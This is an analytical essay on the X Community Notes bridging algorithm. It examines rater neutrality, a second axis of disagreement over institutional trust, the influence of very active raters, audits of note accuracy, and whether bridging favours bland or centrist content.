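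The theorem rests on favourable assumptions. It assumes that ratings follow the formula with no random noise, that the penalties are very light, and that the notes' leanings average out to zero. It also assumes that lenient raters are equally common on both sides. Most importantly, it assumes that quality is unrelated to leaning, so good notes lean left as often as right.

That last assumption could easily fail. If politicians on one side post more falsehoods than their rivals, the accurate notes will mostly lean against that side. In the more general formula that Gamba and colleagues give, the anchor then shifts from zero in the direction opposite to that lean, even when the average rater is perfectly neutral. The accurate notes lose part of their score because some of their quality is, in effect, counted as slant.

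The weights of the penalties determine how far the anchor moves. In simulations with an average rater at 2, the measured anchor was at 1.69 when the penalty on quality was a tenth of the penalty on rater ideology. It was at 0.74 when the two were equal and at 0.04 when the quality penalty was ten times as heavy. X penalizes intercepts five times as heavily as factors, which should keep its anchor closer to true neutrality than equal penalties would, but also makes the ranking rely more on quality being unrelated to leaning.

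The main simulations used 100 notes and 101 raters, whose ideologies had a standard deviation of 1. Gamba and colleagues compared the ten notes that the algorithm scored highest with the ten that were truly best. The chosen notes' total quality was less than 1% below that of the best ten when the average rater was neutral, and 21% below when the average rater was at 2 or −2. The anchor still followed the average rater when ratings were only "helpful" or "not helpful", as they mostly are on X.

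They also tried ratings that did not follow the assumed formula. When people preferred notes close to their own position, the algorithm lost 14% of the available quality even with a neutral average rater. When people also disagreed along a second dimension that the model left out, the algorithm still recovered the ranking almost perfectly with a neutral average rater, but the shortfall grew to 44% when the average rater was at 2 or −2.

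These data are artificial because nobody can observe the true quality of a note on X or point to a neutral rater. The simulations confirm that the mathematics describes the algorithm, but they can't show how far X's own anchor is from neutral. The pool of contributors is probably skewed, as Gamba and colleagues argue, because people choose to take part.

### Approval from both sides

One way out is to stop estimating quality and ask for high ratings from people on both sides of neutral. With one rater at −1 and another at +1, the lower of a note's two ratings is

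quality − size of the note's leaning

Only a note with high quality and little leaning can do well on this measure. The choice of anchor hardly matters for such a note, because shifting the raters changes its score by the shift times its leaning, which is close to zero. Gamba and colleagues therefore see the measure as a partial solution to the problem of choosing an anchor. It selects notes whose quality is clear from almost any viewpoint, but does not rank the slanted ones.

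The rule can reject accurate notes that have a strong leaning. If the bar is 0.4, a mediocre note with a quality of 0.5 and a leaning of 0.1 just passes. Note A, with a quality of 0.8 and a leaning of −1, scores −0.2 and fails. It would need a quality of 1.4 to pass. Leaning here means only that one side rates the note higher than the other does, so even a neutrally worded note can have a strong leaning. The note about the concert photograph would fail if the politician's supporters rated it low because they resented being corrected, even though everything in it was true.

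The escape also requires raters on both sides of the true neutral point. If all the raters are on the right, half at 1 and half at 3, a model may well place them at −1 and +1 and treat them as opposing sides. A right-leaning note with a quality of 0 and a leaning of 1 would then get ratings of 1 and 3 and pass easily.

X applies something like this remedy by rejecting notes whose viewpoint factor is not between −0.5 and 0.5. Shifting the raters doesn't change that factor. But Gamba and colleagues describe another adjustment that shifts the leanings of all notes by the same amount and offsets this by changing the raters' leniency. It plays little part in their argument because it doesn't change the ranking by quality, but it changes which notes fall inside X's limits. So the ratings alone can't determine which notes are unslanted either.

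A platform can set the anchor using information from outside the ratings. It could have experts assess a sample of notes, but that would treat the experts' viewpoint as neutral. It could also use features of the note, such as whether it cites sources. Sourcing is only part of a note's quality, but it doesn't depend on how the raters are labelled.

### The division that the ratings reveal

Even a perfectly placed centre is only the centre of one axis of disagreement, the one that X's model infers from the ratings.

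In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) tested what this axis measures in 13 countries. They estimated the politics of X accounts from the members of parliament the accounts follow, and linked the estimates to a survey in which experts placed parties on political scales. Then they compared the estimates with the viewpoint factors of the notes on the accounts' posts.

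In the United States the match was close. About 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had a factor of one sign, and about 95% of notes on posts by Democratic members had the other. Across the 13 countries, pairs of accounts whose notes fell on opposite sides of zero were in the matching order on the country's main political divide 81% of the time on average, from 73% in Israel to 85% in Poland. In some countries, including Japan and Brazil, that divide reflected attitudes towards elites and institutions as well as left against right.

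This is good evidence that the rule bridges a real political division in each of these countries, but it doesn't show that the division is the only one that matters. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that X gives each rater a single number because, with few contributors, a model with more dimensions might have fitted accidental patterns. The company expected to add dimensions as the number of contributors grew.

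### A second axis

Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one axis is enough by refitting X's basic model with two viewpoint numbers for every rater and note instead of one. They used 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million raters, from the data X had published by 14 June 2026.

A second axis will always seem to explain something. In their fit it accounted for 42.6% of the variation in the notes' positions, but when they shuffled the ratings at random, which destroyed any real pattern, a second axis still accounted for half. They therefore fitted the model to 98% of the ratings and measured how well it predicted the other 2%. The typical error, on X's scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.377 with no axis to 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. So the second axis captures something real and the third adds almost nothing. They used a smaller July release for this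 comparison because X had withdrawn the June file, but an earlier run on the June data, which stopped at two axes, had shown a similar gain.

The improvement might still have reflected the subjects of the notes rather than the viewpoints of the raters. To test this, they removed all notes about COVID and Ukraine and learned the raters' positions from eight other subjects. They then kept those positions fixed, used half of the COVID ratings to place the COVID notes, and predicted the other half. The error was 0.38 with no axis, 0.33 with the first and 0.27 with both. For Ukraine, the corresponding errors were 0.38, 0.35 and 0.28. On both subjects, the second axis reduced the error more than the first, and shuffling the raters' positions on it removed the benefit. People who agree about politics evidently differ in some other way that carries over between subjects such as elections and vaccines.

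The existence of a second division is well supported, but what it represents is less certain. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second axis as trust in institutions such as health agencies, mainstream news outlets and official statistics. Notes about COVID and Ukraine are furthest out on it, while notes about immigration, the subject that most divides left from right, are near its middle. The finding that X's single axis partly reflects attitudes to elites also fits this. But the interpretation is an informed guess, because nobody asked the raters what they trust. Part of the axis may be regional or linguistic, and the axis that carried over between subjects in the COVID and Ukraine test correlated only weakly with the original second axis (0.26).

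People are also distributed differently along the two axes. Those with at least 50 ratings form a left-wing cluster and a right-wing cluster on the first axis, while people at every level of activity are spread continuously along the second. A rule that requires endorsement by two opposed factions suits the first kind of disagreement better, because the second has no obvious point at which to divide people into factions.

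### Notes that divide people over trust

A note might correct a false claim about a vaccine by citing a health agency. Raters who trust the agency would like the note and those who distrust it wouldn't, whether they are on the left or the right. A model with only a political axis can't represent this pattern. If a conservative who trusts the agency and one who distrusts it both approve of some other note, they agree despite a real division, but the model places them at the same point and doesn't count their agreement as bridging.

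To see what happens to notes that divide people over trust, Andreou and Sirivianos took the 20% of notes that divided raters least along the political axis and sorted them by how strongly they divided raters along the second axis. Among those with at least 100 ratings, X had published 71.5% of the group with the least second-axis disagreement and 11.7% of the group with the most. Without a minimum number of ratings, the shares were 45.8% and 2.7%. That gap is proportionally wider partly because notes that divide people on the second axis attract fewer ratings, 58 on average against 118. The gap remains large at every minimum they tried.

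Some of these notes may be less helpful on their merits, as Andreou and Sirivianos point out, so their study doesn't support the conclusion that X suppresses good notes because its model lacks an axis. The intercepts, which serve as X's helpfulness scores, fell in the same way whether the researchers fitted one axis or two. With two axes, the average dropped from 0.80 in the least divisive group to 0.56 in the most divisive. (These intercepts are on a different scale from X's, so its threshold of 0.40 does not apply to them.) Adding the second axis without changing the publication rule would therefore not get these notes published. The one-axis model does lose the information that people at one end of the second axis find them helpful, because it represents each note only by a weak political leaning and a low score.

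Designers who had that information could require agreement across both divisions, which would publish fewer notes, or across either, which would publish more. Anyone who treats agreement as evidence has reason to require both, since a left-wing and a right-wing rater who both trust the health agency will both repeat its mistakes. But the figures suggest that X's present rule already excludes most notes that divide people strongly over trust, even though its model has no number for trust. Published notes usually have some agreement across both divisions, and as a result few appear on questions where trust is the issue.

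Publication rates differ widely between subjects. For each subject, the table shows the publication rate, how strongly the average note divides raters politically, and where the average note lies on the second axis.

| Subject | Published | Average political division | Average position on second axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% | 0.27 | −0.05 |
| Crypto | 22.2% | 0.25 | −0.02 |
| AI and technology | 21.7% | 0.28 | −0.06 |
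| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% | 0.31 | −0.20 |
| Guns | 11.3% | 0.43 | −0.03 |
| COVID and vaccines | 9.0% | 0.44 | −0.19 |
| Climate | 8.7% | 0.48 | −0.09 |
| Elections | 7.4% | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| Immigration | 6.7% | 0.53 | −0.03 |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% | 0.40 | −0.09 |

The rate for all notes is 10.85%. Andreou and Sirivianos assigned subjects by searching for mostly English keywords, which covered only 21% of notes, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern is clear. A note warning of a cryptocurrency scam offends almost nobody, and it is about three times as likely to appear as a note about an election.

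Political division alone doesn't explain the order. Notes about Ukraine divide left from right about as little as notes about AI and technology, but they appear little more than half as often and are much further out on the second axis. Among notes about immigration, elections and guns, nearly all the disagreement runs along the political axis, while notes about Ukraine and about Israel and Gaza spread about as far along the second axis as along the political one.

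A model with a single axis is riskier in countries where ethnic or religious divisions cut across party politics. Meta's own review body, the Oversight Board, which published *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, has warned about models of this kind.

Small language communities face a simpler problem, and most of them need more raters rather than a different rule. Notes in Greek script had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 worldwide, and X published 7.8% of them. After Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%, slightly above the global rate. Of the ten language groups they examined, only Hindi stayed below the global rate after this adjustment, at 9.3%.

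### The people who do most of the rating

The average rater matters a great deal in this model, and a minority of raters cast most of the ratings. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, up to March 2025, half of all raters had rated 29 notes or fewer, while a few very busy raters pulled the mean up to 117.5. Andreou and Sirivianos found that, among raters with at least ten ratings, the busiest 10% cast 61.5% of the ratings and the busiest 1% cast 23.1%. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, counted all 1.3 million raters up to December 2025 and found that about 20% of them cast about 80% of the ratings.

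Busy raters also keep returning to posts by the same accounts. Nudo and colleagues looked at notes on posts by accounts with a known party leaning. As people rated more notes, the number of different accounts whose posts those notes covered levelled off at around 430. If they had picked notes at random, it would have levelled off at around 970.

To measure these people's influence, Nudo and colleagues reran X's published code without them. Removing only the ten busiest raters left 4,587 of 152,565 published notes, or 3%, unpublished in the rerun. That is a lot of influence for ten people in a system meant to register agreement across a whole society. It doesn't show that those notes were bad or that the ten were biased, and some notes probably just fell below a required number of ratings.

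The most active raters are also the most partisan. Nudo and colleagues scored each rater from −1, if all their ratings favoured Democrats, to +1, if all their ratings favoured Republicans. For example, marking a note as helpful when it corrects a Republican's post counts as favouring Democrats. The average score was −0.08, so the pool looked nearly balanced, with a slight Democratic tilt. Among the most active tenth, the two camps were much further apart and the balance shifted towards the Republicans.

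The pool's centre therefore depends on whether one counts people or ratings. The theorem about the anchor averages over people, but it describes the core model without the missing ratings that result when most people rate only a few notes. X's filters also change the average by excluding raters, and the original system excluded about half of them. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research arguing that raters in the minority face pressure to rate like the majority, which would move the average again.

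A score near zero also does not show that a pool is neutral in the sense the theorem requires. If 60 of 100 accurate notes correct Republican posts and 40 correct Democratic ones, a rater who cares only about accuracy and marks them all helpful would score −0.2, which looks more partisan than the actual average of −0.08.

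## How accurate the agreed claims are

A bridging rule with a misplaced centre could still publish mostly true notes. Several teams have checked the claims in notes that won cross-faction agreement, and their results give a fair idea of the precision of published notes. The results are much weaker evidence on whether the agreement made the notes accurate, because testing that would require grading unpublished notes in the same way.

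### The vaccine audit

The best-known check is a 2024 study of Community Notes about COVID-19 vaccines by Matthew Allen, John Ayers and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA*. According to UC San Diego's *Study Finds X's (Formerly Twitter's) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*, the team started from 45,783 notes from December 2022 to December 2023, of which 657 dealt with the vaccines. Evaluators working with an infectious-disease physician and a virologist graded a random sample, which contained 205 notes according to *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*, an article from the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP. They judged 97.5% of the notes (about 200) entirely accurate, 0.5% (about one) inaccurate, and 2% (about four) partially accurate, meaning that they addressed conclusions scientists still debate.

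The sample was random, so the result should hold for vaccine notes of that period generally. One inaccurate note in 205 is compatible with a true inaccuracy rate of up to about 2.7%. The evaluators agreed on accuracy 96% of the time before they settled their differences, but this is little evidence that they graded reliably. Nearly every note got the same grade, so two people grading at random in the same proportions would agree 95% of the time.

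The subject was also fairly easy. About half of the notes concerned supposed side effects and 37% conspiracy theories. One of the researchers, Nimit Desai, said the notes "typically addressed obvious misinformation".

The bigger limitation is that the team graded notes attached to posts and did not compare them with notes that failed. How much the ratings contributed depends on how accurate the proposed notes already were. The table shows the likelihood ratio that cross-faction agreement would need to produce 97.5% precision from different starting levels of accuracy.

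| Share of proposed notes that are accurate | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 39 |
| 80% | 9.8 |
| 95% | 2.1 |
| 97.5% | 1 |

In the last row, the ratings do no work at all. A coin toss would have published equally accurate notes.

Research on the programme's early days suggests the starting point was fairly high. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) describes a 2022 study in which contributors mostly picked posts by political opponents but still wrote accurate notes. Laprevotte cites another in which early notes and professional fact-checkers agreed far more often than they disagreed. Both findings concern notes in general, not only those that won agreement. If they also hold for vaccines, the true position is probably in the lower half of the table.

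### Politics and finance

The broadest audit since then comes from *CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test set for AI fact-checkers. The set draws on notes written in 2025 that X still rated helpful in late March 2026, limited to politics and finance in English, Spanish, French, Japanese and Portuguese. A language model turned each post and its note into short, self-contained claims. A claim counts as false if the post made it and the note refuted it, and as true if the note asserted or confirmed it. One false claim is that 55 million people live in the United States on US visas.

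The team then checked 361 of these claims by hand, judging whether each was true or false when the note appeared. Their judgment matched the label taken from the note 90.3% of the time. Allowing for sample size, the true figure is probably between 87% and 93%.

That is clearly lower than the 97.5% for vaccine notes, but the two numbers measure different things. Singh and colleagues found three recurring causes for the 9.7% of claims that did not match. In some cases the language model had changed the claim, for example by turning "the highest" into "among the highest", which is not an error in the note. In others, the claim depended on a disputed framing, such as the status of Kashmir, and both the note's answer and the auditor's were defensible. In a third group, the note discussed the surrounding context, but its evidence didn't quite establish the specific point. Only the last is plainly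 a weakness in the notes, so their actual error rate may be well below 9.7%.

Other features of the design could make the notes look better than they are. The auditors saw the note, its label and its links while judging the claim, so they may have deferred to the note. Singh and colleagues also left out notes about images and videos, which would exclude the note about the concert photograph. Like the vaccine team, they had no unpublished notes to compare with the published ones.

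Wack and Warren come closer to a comparison, but they compare posts rather than notes. They studied 19,042 posts that users had asked Grok to verify, about half of which it judged true and half false. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. If Grok was right, a false post was about 4.4 times as likely as a true one to have a displayed note. This ratio reflects both which posts contributors chose to write notes about and which notes raters on both sides approved, and the data do not show how much each contributed.

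The 1.6% may overstate how often notes are wrongly attached to accurate posts, because Grok's mistakes could explain most of it. A second AI system, Perplexity, agreed with only 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts in a sample. If the other 16% were really false and received notes at the usual rate of 7.0%, they alone would account for 1.1 percentage points of the 1.6%. A note can also add context that a literally true post leaves out.

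X sometimes shows contributors notes at random, and Laprevotte found that about 91% of the ratings this produced for published notes were favourable. Approval is evidently not limited to people who sought out a particular post. But these raters, too, were judging whether a note was helpful, so the figure can't replace an audit of the notes' accuracy.

### Whether the hard claims get notes

High precision is unsurprising if raters mostly publish corrections of silly claims. Wack and colleagues tested whether they do, using 2,250 posts about vaccines from January 2024 to June 2025, all of which had at least one proposed note. They showed the posts without notes to 382 people, who rated how believable each claim was and how hard it would be to check. Notes had been published on 9.3% of the posts that seemed easiest to check and 5.0% of those that seemed hardest.

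Harder claims drew fewer ratings, and they did not provoke more disagreement. Contributors wrote about as many notes for them, but with each step up the five-point difficulty scale, the leading note received about 6.5 fewer ratings, about five of them favourable. The drop in unfavourable ratings was small enough to be due to chance. Wack and colleagues conclude that raters avoid work. To rule out the possibility that harder claims were more likely to be true, they had a language model with web access check the posts, and it did not find that they were. However, the notes on hard claims had slightly fewer links, so some of the shortfall may reflect weaker notes. The participants also agreed very little about which claims were hard, but such noise usually makes a real effect look smaller rather than creating a false one, so the true gap may be larger.

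The effect on precision is modest, though. Claims that were both plausible and hard to check made up 22% of the posts and, by my estimate from the published rates, about 15% of the posts with a published note.

If notes on those claims were right 80% of the time and all other notes were right, the tilt towards easy claims would raise precision from about 95.6% to 97%.

Contributors also choose what to write about. Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025) report in *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* that contributors often pick lower-risk targets such as scams, and claims that professionals have already checked. No study of proposed notes can detect this selection, because the data don't include the claims that everybody avoided.

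### Agreement or sources

An accurate note may be accurate because of the people who agreed on it or because of the source it links to. Solovev and Pröllochs (2025), in *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*, examined 41,128 notes written between October 2022 and June 2023 and found at least one link in 89% of them. Half of all the links went to media outlets, 18% to public authorities, 7% to scientific literature and 3% to professional fact-checkers. This is the study that found a link more than doubled the odds of a helpful rating, but it did not check whether the notes with links were accurate.

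Researchers disagree about how much Community Notes depend on professional fact-checkers. In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), Borenstein, Warren and colleagues used a longer list of fact-checking sites than earlier researchers and counted the fact-checking pages of ordinary newspapers. At least 5% of 664,000 English notes cited a fact-check. The share was 7% for notes rated helpful and 1% for those rated not helpful. Notes about conspiracy theories and other broad narratives were about twice as likely to cite one, probably because a contributor can't refute a whole conspiracy theory in a short note. Borenstein and colleagues conclude that good notes depend heavily on professional fact-checking.

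Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025) studied 671,358 notes in many languages and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They describe reliance on certified fact-checkers as minimal because so few notes cite them, though they too found that notes citing them were published more often (12.7% against 8.1%).

The direct evidence favors Stewart and colleagues. If only 7% of helpful notes cite a fact-check, those citations cannot account for most of the accuracy. But a contributor may read a fact-check and then link to a document cited in it instead. Augenstein and colleagues point out that verifying a claim often requires calling an expert or a witness, which volunteers rarely do. When volunteers rely on someone who made that call, the left-wing and right-wing raters who approve the note are both depending on the same source.

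Singh and colleagues' tests of AI systems suggest indirectly that much of the notes' accuracy comes from public sources. They scored each system from 0 to 100 on how well it reproduced the labels derived from the notes, giving equal weight to true and false claims. Grok 4.3 scored 71.6 when it could reason but not search the web, 83.8 when it could search, and 85.8 when it was also given the links from the notes. So a single system, with no factions and no vote, could reproduce most of the verdicts from online sources, although some of the pages it found may have repeated the notes.

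A note can also be accurate without a credible source. The vaccine evaluators found that 7% of notes relied on sources with low credibility, such as blogs and tabloids, but that only 2.5% of notes were less than fully accurate. So at least 4.5% of notes were entirely accurate despite a poor source.

A direct test would compare the accuracy of proposed notes that both factions endorsed with that of equally well-sourced notes that only one endorsed. If the two groups were equally accurate, agreement would not be evidence of accuracy beyond the quality of the sources. Without that comparison, the most plausible account is that contributors find decent sources, and raters on both sides then favour notes whose sources they accept.

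### Balanced crowds in experiments

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers choose the claims and decide who judges them. Wack and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Jennifer Allen and others in which groups of as few as twelve laypeople, balanced between left and right, judged news headlines about as accurately as professional fact-checkers. This held even for contentious political stories. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) cites a review that reached the same conclusion about small, diverse groups.

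These results support the premise that ordinary people on both sides can tell true claims from false ones. They are weaker evidence for bridging itself, because the experiments show that combining the judgments of a balanced group can work without requiring both halves to agree. The two methods can give different results. If 95% of the left and 35% of the right accept a headline, a balanced group accepts it by 65% to 35%, but a rule that needs a majority on each side rejects it.

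Contributors on X can also skip a difficult note, unlike participants in an experiment, who judge whatever they are given. The vaccine posts suggest that contributors do skip difficult notes.

Professional fact-checkers may themselves be unreliable. Wack and Warren cite a study in which three hired fact-checkers rated 188 posts and agreed with each other only 59.3% of the time. A crowd could agree with such fact-checkers as often as they agree with one another and still often be wrong. Other research finds high agreement between fact-checking organisations, perhaps because they choose claims they can settle. Singh and colleagues recruited online workers to check parts of their data but did not rely on them to decide whether claims were true, because they thought this required professional experience.

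### Notes that disappear after readers have seen them

In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024. Of these, 13,202 (30.2%) later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Notes on posts about health and politics, and on posts by verified and widely followed accounts, were more likely to disappear.

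Displaying a note changes how people rate it. The number of ratings rose by 39% as soon as a note appeared, and by 90% for notes that later disappeared. People who had usually agreed with the note's author became more favourable, while people who had usually disagreed became less so. The second group cast only 7.9% of the ratings in the four hours before and after display, but a bridging rule gives their opposition a lot of weight.

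Chuai and colleagues say the late ratings may be either a useful correction, in which people from the other side see a poor note for the first time and remove it, or partisan retaliation against sound notes. They favour the second explanation, arguing that ratings stayed positive overall, that earlier work had found X's algorithm good at selecting accurate notes, and that the author's usual opponents turned against notes with high-quality sources. When they reran the algorithm without those opponents' later ratings, the scores of the vanished notes rose.

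Most of this evidence fits either reading. A bridging rule is supposed to look past a positive average rating, and leaving out a note's harshest critics will raise its score whether or not those critics were right. The earlier work cited as support includes the vaccine audit, which covered a single subject. The reaction to good sources is more informative, but the author's usual allies also responded as favorably to notes with low-quality sources as to notes with high-quality ones, so neither camp seems to have been judging the sources.

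Grading the vanished notes for accuracy would settle the matter and also affect estimates of precision. If 98% of the surviving notes and 80% of the vanished ones were accurate, about 93% of all the notes readers saw would have been accurate. Singh and colleagues sampled only notes that had kept their status, so their audit would have missed most of the difference.

### Falsehoods that both sides accepted

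The audits show that rival factions sometimes agree on false claims, but they reveal little about how this happens. The vaccine evaluators found one inaccurate note. Singh and colleagues found about 35 doubtful claims, some of which were not due to errors in the notes. American public opinion and the records of Congress provide clearer examples.

Foreign aid spending is one subject that supporters of both parties get wrong. In a 2015 poll by the health policy organisation KFF, Americans guessed on average that foreign aid took up about a quarter of the federal budget. The real share was around 1%, and only about one person in twenty knew it. Even if everyone who knew the answer had supported the same party, and that party had made up only 30% of the public, five in six of its supporters would still not have known.

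The premise that each faction is more likely to endorse a true claim than a false one failed here. Most people in both parties found "about a quarter" plausible and "about 1%" absurd. Bridging would have made matters worse if raters had gone by instinct. But the budget is public, and anyone who followed a link to it would have learned the correct figure.

The belief that Iraq held banned weapons was harder to correct. In October 2002 Congress authorised the use of force against Iraq in a resolution stating that the country continued to possess "a significant chemical and biological weapons capability". In the Senate, 48 of 49 Republicans and 29 of 50 Democrats voted for it. Under the Remesh rule, which uses the lowest approval rate in any group, the resolution would have scored 0.58 in the Senate and 0.39 in the House, where 81 of 207 voting Democrats supported it.

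Those votes were about going to war, so they probably understate how many Democrats believed the factual claim. Senator Edward Kennedy, who voted against the resolution, had said two weeks earlier that Saddam Hussein was seeking and developing weapons of mass destruction. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It found only some old munitions.

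Conditional independence failed in this case. Both parties relied on the same intelligence agencies, and in 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that most of the agencies' key judgments on the subject were overstated or went beyond the underlying evidence. The parties' biases may not have been fully opposed either, since a year after the 11 September 2001 attacks few politicians on either side wanted to seem complacent about a threat. Raters could not have caught the error by following a note's link. A contributor in 2002 could have cited the CIA's public report that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and a careful rater from either party who opened it would have found what the note claimed.

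## Whether bridging favours bland, centrist or status-quo positions

Even accurate notes can give readers a distorted picture if the rule for choosing them leaves out some kinds of truth more than others. Critics say that bridging favours bland statements, pulls towards the political centre and protects the status quo. They often make these charges together, but one could be true without the others.

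### Bland statements

Suppose a right-wing government has been in office for a year and contributors propose three notes about unemployment, each vaguer than the last. The acceptance rates are invented, and the two factions are the same size.

| Claim | Left accepts | Right accepts | Share of everyone | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rose from 4.1% to 4.9% | 80% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
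| Unemployment rose | 90% | 56% | 73% | 56% |
| Unemployment changed | 98% | 96% | 97% | 96% |

When a specific claim implies a vaguer one, anyone consistent who accepts the first must accept the second, so acceptance can only rise as claims get vaguer. The vaguer claim is also more likely to be true. Bland notes therefore give readers less information without being less accurate. An audit that checks only accuracy can't detect this problem, because a system that published only notes like "unemployment changed" would have almost perfect precision.

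Any vote on acceptability has this weakness, including majority rule, but bridging makes it worse. From the first row to the last, the share of everyone who accepts the claim rises by 37 points, while the lowest acceptance rate among the factions rises by 56 points, because the reluctant faction's acceptance has more room to rise when the awkward detail is removed.

X, though, asks raters whether a note is helpful, so someone who fully accepts that unemployment changed can still mark the note down for telling readers nothing. The charge should therefore apply more strongly to Polis and Remesh, which ask people whether they agree. On X, the more likely loss is the one between the first row and the second, where the note keeps its point but drops the size of the increase.

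In *Bridging Algorithms as Practical Tools for Depolarisation*, an essay for peacebuilders published by ICIP, a Catalan peace institute, Luke Thorburn writes that people agree more easily on platitudes about a harmonious future than on the precise clauses of a peace agreement. He describes a familiar diplomatic move in which negotiators who can't agree on how to divide benefits and burdens agree to divide them "fairly", which keeps the talks going and postpones the dispute. Ranking by cross-faction approval can push such vague wording to the top, and he sees some of this in the Israeli and Palestinian dialogues.

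The groups in those dialogues turned out to share the values of peace, equality and human life, which few people anywhere would reject. But the same project produced five joint demands to world leaders, each with at least 90% support on every side. Participants ranked an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages first, a specific demand about the most contested subject of the moment. Konya and colleagues had asked them to rank the final statements as well as approve them, since people may agree with several statements without finding them equally important. Ranking works against blandness because people may all approve of a platitude without putting it first. However, the participants were all peacebuilders, so they probably had more to agree on than their societies did.

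Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested the diplomats' intuition directly. They measured how much people would disagree about what a statement means in practice. Raters, simulated by a language model, judged whether the statement would permit or prohibit each of a set of concrete cases. If x is the average judgment that it permits a case, from 0 to 1, the case scores

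4 × x × (1 − x)

This score is 0 when everyone gives the same clear answer and 1 when opinion splits evenly. A statement's ambiguity is its average score over all the cases.

The researchers expected ambiguous statements to bridge better. In four Polis conversations, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria, they found no significant association between a statement's ambiguity and its approval rate in whichever group approved of it less. They also looked at an experiment in which small groups of British people rated statements that an AI system had written to express their common ground. When a statement was more ambiguous, fewer people agreed strongly and more agreed slightly or were neutral, while the amount of disagreement barely changed.

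These results count against the idea that ambiguous wording easily wins approval from both sides, but they don't show that bridging avoids blandness. The simulated raters' scores correlated only moderately with those of human raters (0.48), and Dong and colleagues checked this on just 20 university speech policies. A measure this noisy could easily miss a real association. The study also looked at proposals rather than factual claims. Most importantly, a claim can be empty without being ambiguous. "Unemployment changed" is clear, so it would score close to zero for ambiguity, yet it is the blandest claim in the table.

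### Bland subjects

A bridging rule can also favour bland subjects, even if every item it selects is precise. Milli, Thorburn and colleagues explored this in *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, using data on 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. A simple form of bridging raised the quality of the websites behind the top-ranked links, but it could also push down links about controversial topics. The two effects may be connected. If low-quality websites publish a lot about politics, a ranking that moves politics down will improve average quality without distinguishing good political articles from bad ones.

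Their remedy is to take account of topic when ranking. Suppose a feed has room for four articles and must choose from these eight:

| Topic | Cross-faction approval of each article |
|---|---|
| Recipes | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 |
| Immigration | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |

Simple bridging fills the feed with recipes. Bridging within topics can prevent this, for example by reserving two places for each topic's highest-scoring articles. The feed then shows the recipes scoring 0.9 and 0.8 and the immigration articles scoring 0.5 and 0.3. Someone has to decide how many places each topic gets, since that can't be determined from the votes on the articles.

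In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tried something similar on real feeds. They gave 9,386 people a browser extension that could rearrange what they saw on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 US election, and randomly assigned them to one of five new rankings or to no change. For the 1,433 people in the "Diverse Approval" group, the extension replaced posts about political and social issues with other posts on such issues that a language model predicted both the average Republican and the average Democrat would find valuable, interesting and engaging. If such posts made up less than 15% of a feed, the extension added more, so the amount of politics did not fall.

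So a platform can bridge without hiding politics. It is less clear whether the remaining political posts were bland. People in this group spent significantly less time on X, possibly because they found the posts dull. Their knowledge of the news did not change significantly, and neither did that of any other group in the experiment, including one whose feeds contained extra news. The team had not systematically validated the language model's predictions, so some of the posts may not have appealed to both sides.

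Bridging within topics suits a feed, which has to show something, but it has a serious drawback for fact-checks. X applies the same threshold to notes on every subject, and it publishes notes on scams about four times as often as notes on immigration. It could even out these rates by publishing the highest-scoring tenth of notes on each subject. But in the example above, bridging within topics gave the second immigration article a place with an approval score of 0.3. A note chosen that way would have won more agreement than is usual for its subject, which is much weaker evidence of truth than the endorsement of both factions.

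Designers largely accept the criticism that bridging favours bland content. Ovadya (2022), in *Bridging-Based Ranking*, a report that urges platforms to adopt the idea, hopes for content that brings people together "including around divisive topics". But he also writes that some ranking systems may need to promote information the public needs over content that is "bridge-building but frivolous". This is a fair answer, but it means that agreement can't be the only criterion. Raters of notes are already asked whether a note is helpful, which provides a second criterion if they take the question seriously.

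### Midway positions and shared ones

A position that both factions endorse need not lie midway between them, though the charge of centrism usually confuses the two. Suppose a politician's supporters say that 50,000 people came to his rally and his opponents say 4,000. Both sides think the midpoint, 27,000, is absurd. Then somebody counts heads in an aerial photograph and gets 6,000. His opponents accept this at once, and most of his supporters accept it when they see the picture. The figure that both sides come to accept is very close to the opponents' original claim.

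Both wings can also agree on something that the centre rejects. The far left and the far right may both believe that a security agency has been reading citizens' messages, while moderates, who trust the agency, don't. The formula behind Community Notes favours such a claim over a compromise that only moderates like. Take three raters with viewpoint factors of −1, 0 and +1, and ignore the penalties and differences in leniency:

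| Note | Left (−1) | Centre (0) | Right (+1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise that only moderates like | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Claim that only the wings like | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |

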